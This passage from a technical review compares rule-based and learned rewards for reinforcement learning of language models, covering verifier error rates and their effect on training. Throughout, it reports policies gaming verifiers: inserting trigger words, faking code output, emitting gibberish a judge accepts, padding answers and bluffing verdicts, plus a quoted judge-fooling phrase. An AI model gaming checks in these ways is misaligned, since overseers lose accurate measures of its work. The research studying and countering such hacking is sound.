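- The check is cheap enough to run on every response.
- Training will last long enough for the policy to exploit a learned score.

A reward model has few chances to make a serious mistake when a developer uses it to pick the best of four responses, but many more when it is used to train a policy over thousands of updates.

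Six tasks show how the conditions work in practice:

| Task | Possible rule | Does a pass mean success? | Better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Compare the answer with the known result | Almost always | Rule |
| Competitive programming | Run the program on hidden tests | Usually, if the tests are thorough | Rule |
| Database query | Run the query and compare the rows it returns | Usually, if the test data are varied | Rule |
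| "Answer in under 100 words" | Count the words | Only for the length | Rule for length, reward model for content |
| Translation | Compare with a reference translation | Often not | Reward model |
| Poem | Count lines or syllables | No | Reward model |

Arithmetic is the simplest case. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, and a response that ends with any other number is wrong.

For competitive programming, someone has to supply good tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition sites that don't publish their full tests. It had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large inputs that would make slow solutions time out. It then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that known incorrect submissions failed.

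For a database query, the rule runs both the policy's query and a reference query and compares the results. Suppose the question is which customers placed an order in 2024. A query that doesn't filter by year still passes if the test database contains only orders from 2024. Testing on several databases makes such false passes less likely. The reference query may also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions.

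A rule that counts words can reliably check whether a response has fewer than 100 words, but it also passes a response that only says "No". *Tülu 3* reports that its policies over-optimised on prompts with constraints like this. A developer can use the rule to check the word limit and a reward model to score everything else.

A rule also has to pass good responses, and rules based on matching words can fail to do this in translation. Suppose the reference is "The doctor did not approve the treatment." Dropping "not" keeps six of the seven words but reverses the meaning. "The physician rejected the therapy" is a reasonable translation, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference. A word-matching rule would score the incorrect translation higher. Simple rules can still check details, such as whether all the numbers from the original appear in the translation.

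For a poem, code can check that a sonnet has 14 lines but not whether anyone would want to read it.

Some tasks that look checkable only partly meet the conditions. DeepSeek trained on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess passes 12.5% to 25% of the time. It excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering, where evaluation takes a long time. It reports no large improvement over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, on these tasks.

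### How DeepSeek combined the two

DeepSeek says it didn't use reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore trained only on the accuracy and format rules. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several responses raised it to 86.7%, higher than the average human competitor's score. However, the model's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it performed poorly on general writing and questions outside its training tasks.

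DeepSeek-R1 was meant to fix these problems. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then trained it with rules. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of which had nothing to do with reasoning. For some questions in this set that rules could not grade, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers with references. A final stage of reinforcement learning used the reward

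$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}},$$

with

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{rule}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The reasoning term applied to prompts in maths, code, science and logic, and the general term to other requests. One reward model scored helpfulness based only on the part of the response after the reasoning, and another scored safety based on the whole response. DeepSeek trained the safety model on responses labelled safe or unsafe instead of on preference pairs.

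The language term is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the term, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the mixing stayed limited and maths results stayed about the same, but coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the output easier to read.

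The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It says that more steps with the preference reward might lead to reward hacking. These are the results before and after that stage, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero for comparison:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 before the final stage | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
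| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The largest percentage-point gains in the final stage were on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares chatbots' responses. Adding preference rewards should produce gains like these, but the table can't separate their effect from that of the rule-based rewards, which DeepSeek used throughout the stage. The Arena-Hard gain may also overstate the improvement for users. DeepSeek labelled the helpfulness model's training pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's format, so the policy trained on criteria similar to the test's.

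DeepSeek's evidence for reward hacking is a plot from a run with its helpfulness reward model. The reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell, even though DeepSeek had matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses to prevent length bias. DeepSeek concludes that the policy exploited flaws in the reward model. But responses to general prompts may have improved while the policy lost some of its coding skill, since the helpfulness model had learned only from non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek doesn't report an otherwise identical run with a rule-based reward, so we can't tell from the plot whether a rule would have done better.

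### Direct comparisons

*Tülu 3* includes a more direct test. The team trained policies on GSM8K problems with PPO, using either the rule-based reward alone or the rule-based reward plus a reward model's score, each at six KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The rule alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the scores made the average over all benchmarks noisier. The team therefore advises against using the scores.

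This result comes from a single dataset where a rule works very well, and the team reports it only as a plot. Adding the two rewards also mixes their units. If a correct answer earns 10 points, reward model scores that differ by 1 point within a group hardly matter, but scores that differ by 15 can rank a wrong answer above a right one. The team did get better results by starting PPO's value model from the reward model instead of the policy.

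*Tülu 3* trained its models with rule-based rewards in a final stage, after preference training. At 8 billion parameters, this stage improved all three skills that the rules checked, raising GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6%, MATH from 42.0% to 43.7% and IFEval from 81.1% to 82.4%. The average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, and the safety average fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. At 70 billion parameters, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 93.5% and the overall average rose by 0.1 points.

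Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared a rule, a reward model and a combination of the two that they call HERO. HERO first applies the rule and then uses the reward model only to rank responses with the same verdict. Within each of these two sets, it rescales the scores to a number u from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the response fails,} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if it passes.} \end{cases}$$

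Suppose α and β are both 0.05, two correct responses score 4 and 2, and two wrong ones score 3 and −1. The correct responses get rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, and the wrong ones get 0.05 and −0.05. The wrong response that scored 3 therefore gets a lower reward than the correct one that scored 2. Adding scores to verdicts doesn't guarantee this ordering, and Tao and colleagues found that such naive combinations made training less stable. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

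They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 maths problems at a time. Some sets had answers that a rule can check easily. Others had answers that can take many forms, so the rule often rejects correct ones. These are average accuracies on four easy-to-verify tests and two hard-to-verify ones:

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
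|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

When training used easy-to-verify problems, the rule did slightly better than the reward model on both kinds of test. When training used hard-to-verify problems, the rule left accuracy on the easy-to-verify tests slightly below the starting model's, while the reward model raised it by 7 points. The better choice therefore depended on how well the rule fitted the training problems. With a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, the difference was much smaller (35.4 for the reward model and 34.6 for the rule).

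HERO had the highest average on both kinds of test, whichever problems it trained on. Its largest lead was on hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems, where it scored 11.7 points higher than the reward model. The smaller differences are less certain. One of the two hard-to-verify tests has only 250 problems, with one response to each, so sampling error alone is about 3 points. GPT-4o graded these responses against reference answers.

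HERO's success is consistent with *Tülu 3*. *Tülu 3* added reward model scores directly to the verdicts, whereas HERO prevents the scores from overriding a verdict. HERO also used a reward model specialised for maths.

HERO's safeguard doesn't cover prompts where every response fails, because the reward model alone determines how those responses are ranked. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even rewards as close as −0.05 and 0.05 become advantages of −1 and 1. A small α therefore doesn't limit the reward model's influence on these prompts.

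### The costs of all-or-nothing rewards

HERO addresses two weaknesses of 0/1 rewards. The first is that they give no partial credit. A solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same 0 as a page of nonsense. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per response, and later twice that, but the accuracy rule gave the whole response a single score. If the answer was right, training reinforced every step, including any mistakes that canceled out.

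Partial credit doesn't require a learned reward. For short factual answers, a common rule is the F1 score, which combines the share of the response's words that appear in the reference (precision, P) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the response (recall, R):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the response is "Marie Sklodowska Curie", word-level precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match would give 0. But "Pierre Curie" gets an F1 of 0.5 despite naming the wrong person, and an average F1 of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the responses passed.

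*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rule-based rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions using a search tool. The rewards were exact match, F1, which gives partial credit, and F1 plus a format reward. All three versions improved greatly on the untrained model, which matched the reference answer 9.2% of the time. But after equal amounts of training, the exact-match version was the worst in all three repetitions, even when judged by exact matches. Partial credit probably helps because it creates more differences in reward within each group, but the paper doesn't establish this, and it tests only one small model trained on one set of questions.

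The second weakness is that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all responses pass or all fail. If each of G responses passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance that one response passes | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |

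The same figures apply to pass rates of 99%, 95% and 90%. A policy therefore learns most often from problems that it sometimes solves. Larger groups help with harder problems but take more compute to generate. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards. This keeps them from diluting the update, but generating them has already used compute.

A reward can stay at 0 because the problems are too hard or because the program fails to find the answer in the response. Verma's checklist for this case starts with the variation within groups, the code that extracts the answer and the format reward.

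### Improvement from random rewards

A policy's test results can rise during rule-based training for reasons unrelated to the rule. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, the 500-problem test that DeepSeek also used, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain was much smaller on the newer AIME 2025 test.

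The result is surprising because random rewards contain no information about which responses are correct. Each response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents this. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before the limit applies. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only decreases are limited. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code to solve problems, which often works.

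Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards combined with clipping help the model retrieve memorised answers. Random rewards produced no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such rewards activate memorised answers.

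Neither explanation is conclusive. A study cited by Gupta and Joshi found gains in models outside the Qwen family, calculated that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful signal, and attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other experiments in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports gains from training without correct answers, even with clipping turned off, but its rewards depended on the format and length of the response, so they weren't random.

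*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) looks at the prompt instead. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The two set-ups led to very different results after 500 steps, although neither the rewards nor the strings contained any mathematics. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that prompts can bring out abilities a model already has, and that random updates sometimes reinforce them.

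These findings don't change what a pass means, but they make a rising test result weaker evidence that the reward is good. In the original experiment, correct rewards improved accuracy by only 7.7 points more than random ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend comparing any new reward with random and format-only rewards. They advise doing so on more than one model family, with tests published after the models' training data were collected. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

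DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise on AIME 2024 needs the same caution, because its base model's training data extend to July 2024, several months after that exam. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad provides stronger evidence because it took place after the data cutoff. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 88.1% of its problems, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base model. Memorised answers can't easily explain that difference, but without a random-reward run for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rule.

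## How often are verifiers wrong, and what do their errors do to training?

Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes, and either can make the pass rate differ from the true success rate. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" and the rule compares text. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, such as a program that fails only on inputs the tests don't cover.

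### From success rate to pass rate

Let p be the probability that a response is correct, n the probability that the verifier rejects a correct response, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Correct responses contribute p(1 − n) to the pass rate and wrong responses contribute (1 − p)f, so

$$\text{pass rate} = p(1-n) + (1-p)f = f + p\,(1 - n - f).$$

With p = 0.5, n = 0.14 and f = 0.01, the pass rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.435. A policy that solves half of the problems appears to solve 43.5% of them, and each percentage point increase in its true success rate raises the pass rate by only 0.85 points.

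A developer who knows n and f can solve the equation for p, but only while both rates stay the same. Suppose the policy learns to write answers in the form the rule accepts, and n falls from 0.14 to 0.04. The pass rate rises to 48.5% although the policy solves no more problems than before.

The reliability of a single verdict also depends on p. These figures keep n at 0.14 and f at 0.01:

| True success rate | Pass rate | Accepted responses that are correct | Rejected responses that are correct |
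|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 82% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 98.9% | 12% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 99.9% | 56% |

A false-positive rate of 1% makes almost a fifth of the passes wrong on problems that the policy rarely solves. Most of the rejections are wrong on problems that it nearly always solves.

### Error rates of mathematical verifiers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured these errors for the rules that many open projects use in training, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets and collected two responses to each problem from language models of different strengths, for a total of 8,000 responses. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. To check GPT-4o, two people labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a science dataset, and agreed with it almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement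 and 0 is chance).

They tested three rule-based verifiers on the responses of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was about 99% or higher for all three on every dataset. Recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, or 1 − n, was lower:

| Verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
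|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The study's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, fits only the VERL verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two parse mathematical notation, but they still miss some equivalent answers. In one rejected response, the policy gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. In another, the policy wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n.

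The verifiers had lower recall on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, because only strong models solve them and the rules often fail to match their correct answers. The false-negative rate can therefore rise as a policy improves. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of questions from general science and other fields, the three verifiers accepted only 35%, 58% and 47% of correct responses.

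Small choices in a verifier's code can greatly change which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. The audit also found false positives in one verifier, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, presumably because of a relative tolerance for rounding.

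Model-based verifiers more often err by accepting wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The factor 1 − n − f is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model. Another model they list showed the opposite pattern, accepting only 2% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

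### Errors without a pattern

The same factor determines what random errors do to training. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − n and a wrong one earns f, so the difference is

$$J = (1-n) - f = 1 - n - f,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when each reward is wrong with a fixed probability. In their simplest model, the success rate on a problem changes at the speed

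$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. If n + f is below 1, the policy improves. If n + f equals 1, correct and wrong responses earn the same on average and the policy learns nothing. If n + f is above 1, wrong responses earn more and training makes the policy worse.

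At p = 0.5, the verifier with n = 0.14 and f = 0.01 slows learning to 86% of its speed with perfect rewards. If n and f are both 0.3, learning slows to 40%. In the model, the policy still reaches the same final accuracy but takes longer. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

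*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also added random errors to unit-test rewards, in 25 combinations of rates. These are the highest average test rewards that some of the runs reached:

| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

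With the false negative and false positive rates both at 30%, the peak was only about 0.02 lower than with both at 5%. The clear loss came with both at 50%, where J is 0. That run's peak of 0.781 isn't evidence that the model learned anything, because a peak can occur near the start of a run. The sweep used only one random seed, which is too few to tell whether false negatives or false positives do more harm at the same rate.

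Random errors can harm training in practice. One study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also lowers final performance when the training budget is fixed.

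When training penalizes drift from the reference model, noise lowers the best policy's success rate because it shrinks the reward but not the penalty. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and β is 0.5. Under the formula for the best policy given earlier, perfect rewards lead to a success rate of σ(1/0.5), or 88%, where σ is now the logistic function. With J = 0.4, the rate is σ(0.4/0.5), or 69%, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

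### Errors that the policy can trigger

Real verifiers make systematic errors rather than random ones. The rule that rejects 45° will reject it every time, and a test suite that accepts a faulty program will always accept it. A policy can learn to avoid false rejections and to exploit false acceptances.

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every response containing the word "Certainly". The policy solves 30% of its problems and uses the word in 2% of both its correct and its incorrect responses. Then f is 0.02, n is 0 and J is 0.98, which looks excellent. But responses with the word always pass and the others pass 30% of the time, so training makes the word more common. Once every response contains it, f is 1 and all rewards are equal, so GRPO has nothing left to learn from.

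Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this experiment. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where ordinary code can compute the true answer, and added errors to the verifier on purpose. Their results depended on the kind of error:

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
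| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the true one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything with "python" | Falls to almost zero |

In the second case, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned normally. In the third, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, so nearly every response earned the full reward.

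The two words affected accuracy differently because the policies learned different habits along with them. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" mostly kept its correct working and added the word at the start. The one that learned to write "python" produced code, pretended to run it and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

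Egashira and colleagues attribute the outcomes to two quantities: how often the policy initially produces the trigger, and how much more reward it earns with the trigger than without it. Training can't reinforce a trigger that the policy never produces. The policy also gains little from a trigger on problems it already solves, so the incentive to exploit such errors is strongest on hard problems. The overall error rate doesn't measure either quantity. The experiment covers one arithmetic task and artificial triggers, but policies have found similar weaknesses in real model-based verifiers.

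### Adding a model to the rule

False negatives waste correct responses, but a language model used as a second verifier can recover some of them. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid verifier that consults a language model only when the rule rejects a response. On DeepscaleR, adding a general model with 1.5 billion parameters to the Hugging Face rule raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% but lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

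Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO raised its average on six maths tests from 41.0 to 55.0 with a rule-based verifier alone, and to 57.3 with the hybrid verifier. Training took 25.7% longer with the hybrid, and its advantage persisted as training continued.

A better second opinion ought to help more. The researchers fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. On responses that the rule had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. In training it did worse. These are the best results from each run, with "general-verifier" being a model that another team had fine-tuned for the purpose:

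| Verifier | Trained on DeepscaleR, maths tests | Trained on Skywork-OR1, maths tests | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule and untrained model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule and the team's fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The last row reflects reward hacking. After about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's responses fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted as the answer. The 55.6 is from the best checkpoint, so it understates how badly the run ended.

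The researchers tested how widespread the weakness was by giving a range of verifiers 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted openings such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" 21.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 35.0% afterwards. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted fake explanations 37.8% of the time.

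xVerify-3B, another fine-tuned verifier, accepted about 1% or less of the main types of attack, so fine-tuning was not the problem in itself. Throughout a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more to influence. The results fit this explanation, but the verifiers also differ in size and training data.

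A successful training run doesn't show that a verifier is robust. The untrained model accepted answers consisting of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the policy trained with it never exploited this error. Huang and colleagues think their policies were too weak to find it, so a stronger policy might still do so.

Others have seen worse outcomes with language models as the only verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of the policy's responses ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Training the judge to reject the tricks found so far prevented these collapses, but a new search found others that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

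### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

The pass rate can rise while the success rate falls. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, so 48% of all responses are both correct and accepted. Later it accepts 80%, and half of those are wrong. The average reward has risen by 20 percentage points, but the share of responses that are both correct and accepted has dropped to 40%.

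Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the general condition. Write a for the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the success rate is a(1 − q), and it falls whenever

$$a\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{da}{dt}.$$

The left side is what the policy loses as wrong responses replace correct ones, and the right side is what it gains from passing more often. Wrong responses that already pass contribute to the update, so q can grow faster when it is larger. In a small simulation, correctness improved when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

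They also produced the effect in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the verifier's error easy to find by first training the model on examples, 30% of which copied the hint. The experiment shows that the acceptance rate can far exceed the rate of correct responses, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

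The training log doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts two responses to one prompt, but only one is correct. Both get a reward of 1 whichever one it is, so the gradients and updated weights are also the same. If an automatic correction uses only this record and suppresses the wrong response when the first is correct, it will suppress the correct response when the second is. Moya and colleagues prove that no automatic method using only this record can detect accepted errors, identify them, or reduce them without losing correct responses.

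The proof assumes that nobody brings in outside knowledge about correctness. A developer who reads a few responses and sees the policy copying the hint has brought in such knowledge. Moya and colleagues call these checks audits, and built a correction to the update that lowers the probability of responses an audit has found wrong without reducing the growth in acceptance. Auditing every accepted response brought the digit model to 97.2% correct, and auditing a random quarter of them brought it to 95.2%.

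Audits are also the simplest way to estimate an error rate. If a developer checks 100 randomly chosen responses that the verifier passed and finds no mistakes, the true share of wrong passes is probably below 3%. This estimate applies only to the policy that produced those responses, since a later version may have learned new ways to get wrong responses past the verifier.

### Testing faulty verifiers against an exact one

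Most studies have no perfect verifier to compare against, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. A model must explain why a program that controls access to a computer system allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features that determined the decision, such as the user's role or the target site. The set-up has 124,416 possible requests, few enough to compute exactly which features determined each decision. The exact reward measures how well the features the model names match the true ones. The researchers trained models with faulty verifiers, then scored them with this exact reward.

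One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were sufficient to settle the decision. Suppose three features decide the outcome and the policy names eight, including those three. The list is sufficient, so it earns full marks. Its precision is only 3/8 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.55. A second verifier rewarded recall alone, and a third looked only at whether the policy stated the right decision. The true score before training was 0.731:

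| Verifier used in training | Final score according to that verifier | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the first two faulty verifiers, the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features. With the third, nearly every response soon passed, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. Some other faults did no harm. A verifier that couldn't tell closely related features apart still led to true scores of 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs, because it usually ranked explanations in the right order.

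Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The recall-only verifier did so 13% of the time, slightly less often than a verifier that made random errors on about 15% of the features. It differed in that its errors gave explanations too much credit and the policy could produce them at will. The sufficiency check did harm in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the amount of harm varied and the researchers could not explain why. They tested only small policies on this one kind of task.

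### Gaming instructions that code can check

A verifier that checks the form of a response is almost never wrong, as long as form is all the user wants. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of what can happen when the user also wants a good answer. Judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to a question 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model responded "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Code would pass this response because it contains five numbers, but the judges rated it 2.00 as an answer to the question.

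Training on such checks makes this more common. The team trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with one to five checkable constraints. Averaged over five set-ups, responses met the constraints on 44.9% of test prompts after training, up from 27.0%, but their average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality, so its biases affect these scores, but quality fell in every set-up.

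Their remedy adds a small bonus if the reference model rates the response as a plausible answer to the request without its constraints. Two of the reference model's responses set the range, one written with the constraints and one without. A response more predictable than the one written without constraints gets no reward at all, because rewarding predictability without a limit produced repeated phrases. With this bonus, constraint satisfaction rose less, to 34.6%, but quality stayed at 4.59.

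Format rules for reasoning have the same weakness. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, show a response to a medical question in which the reasoning section contains only the answer. A rule that only checks for the section would still reward this response. Bin Tarek and Beheshti add a penalty when the section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". This blocks one shortcut, but someone has to anticipate which phrases to list.

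### Rewards that teach a model to bluff

For some questions, a verifier can confirm one answer but not the opposite one. If a policy's output identifies a bug in a program and includes an input that triggers it, running the program on that input confirms the bug. But no finite set of tests can fully confirm that a program is correct. If training rewards a verdict of "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it also rewards that verdict for faulty programs whose bugs the tests miss.

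Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when this teaches a policy to bluff, meaning to call a faulty program correct. Let b be the reward for "correct", which the policy gets without a check, r the reward for a working counterexample, and s the share of the policy's counterexamples that work. On a faulty program, the bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns sr on average, so honesty should survive if

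$$\frac{s\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One of the code models began with s = 0.735. If r is 1, an attempt is worth 0.735, which is more than the bluff is worth when b is 0.5 but less when b is 0.9.

The researchers tested this on logic problems, on faulty programs and on school maths with "I don't know" as the unchecked answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Slightly below 1, the result depended on whether the policy got better at finding proofs or counterexamples before bluffs replaced its attempts. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic problems, all four runs with a real checker recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. Four control runs rewarded attempts at random at the same initial rate, so better attempts earned no more reward, and all four collapsed.

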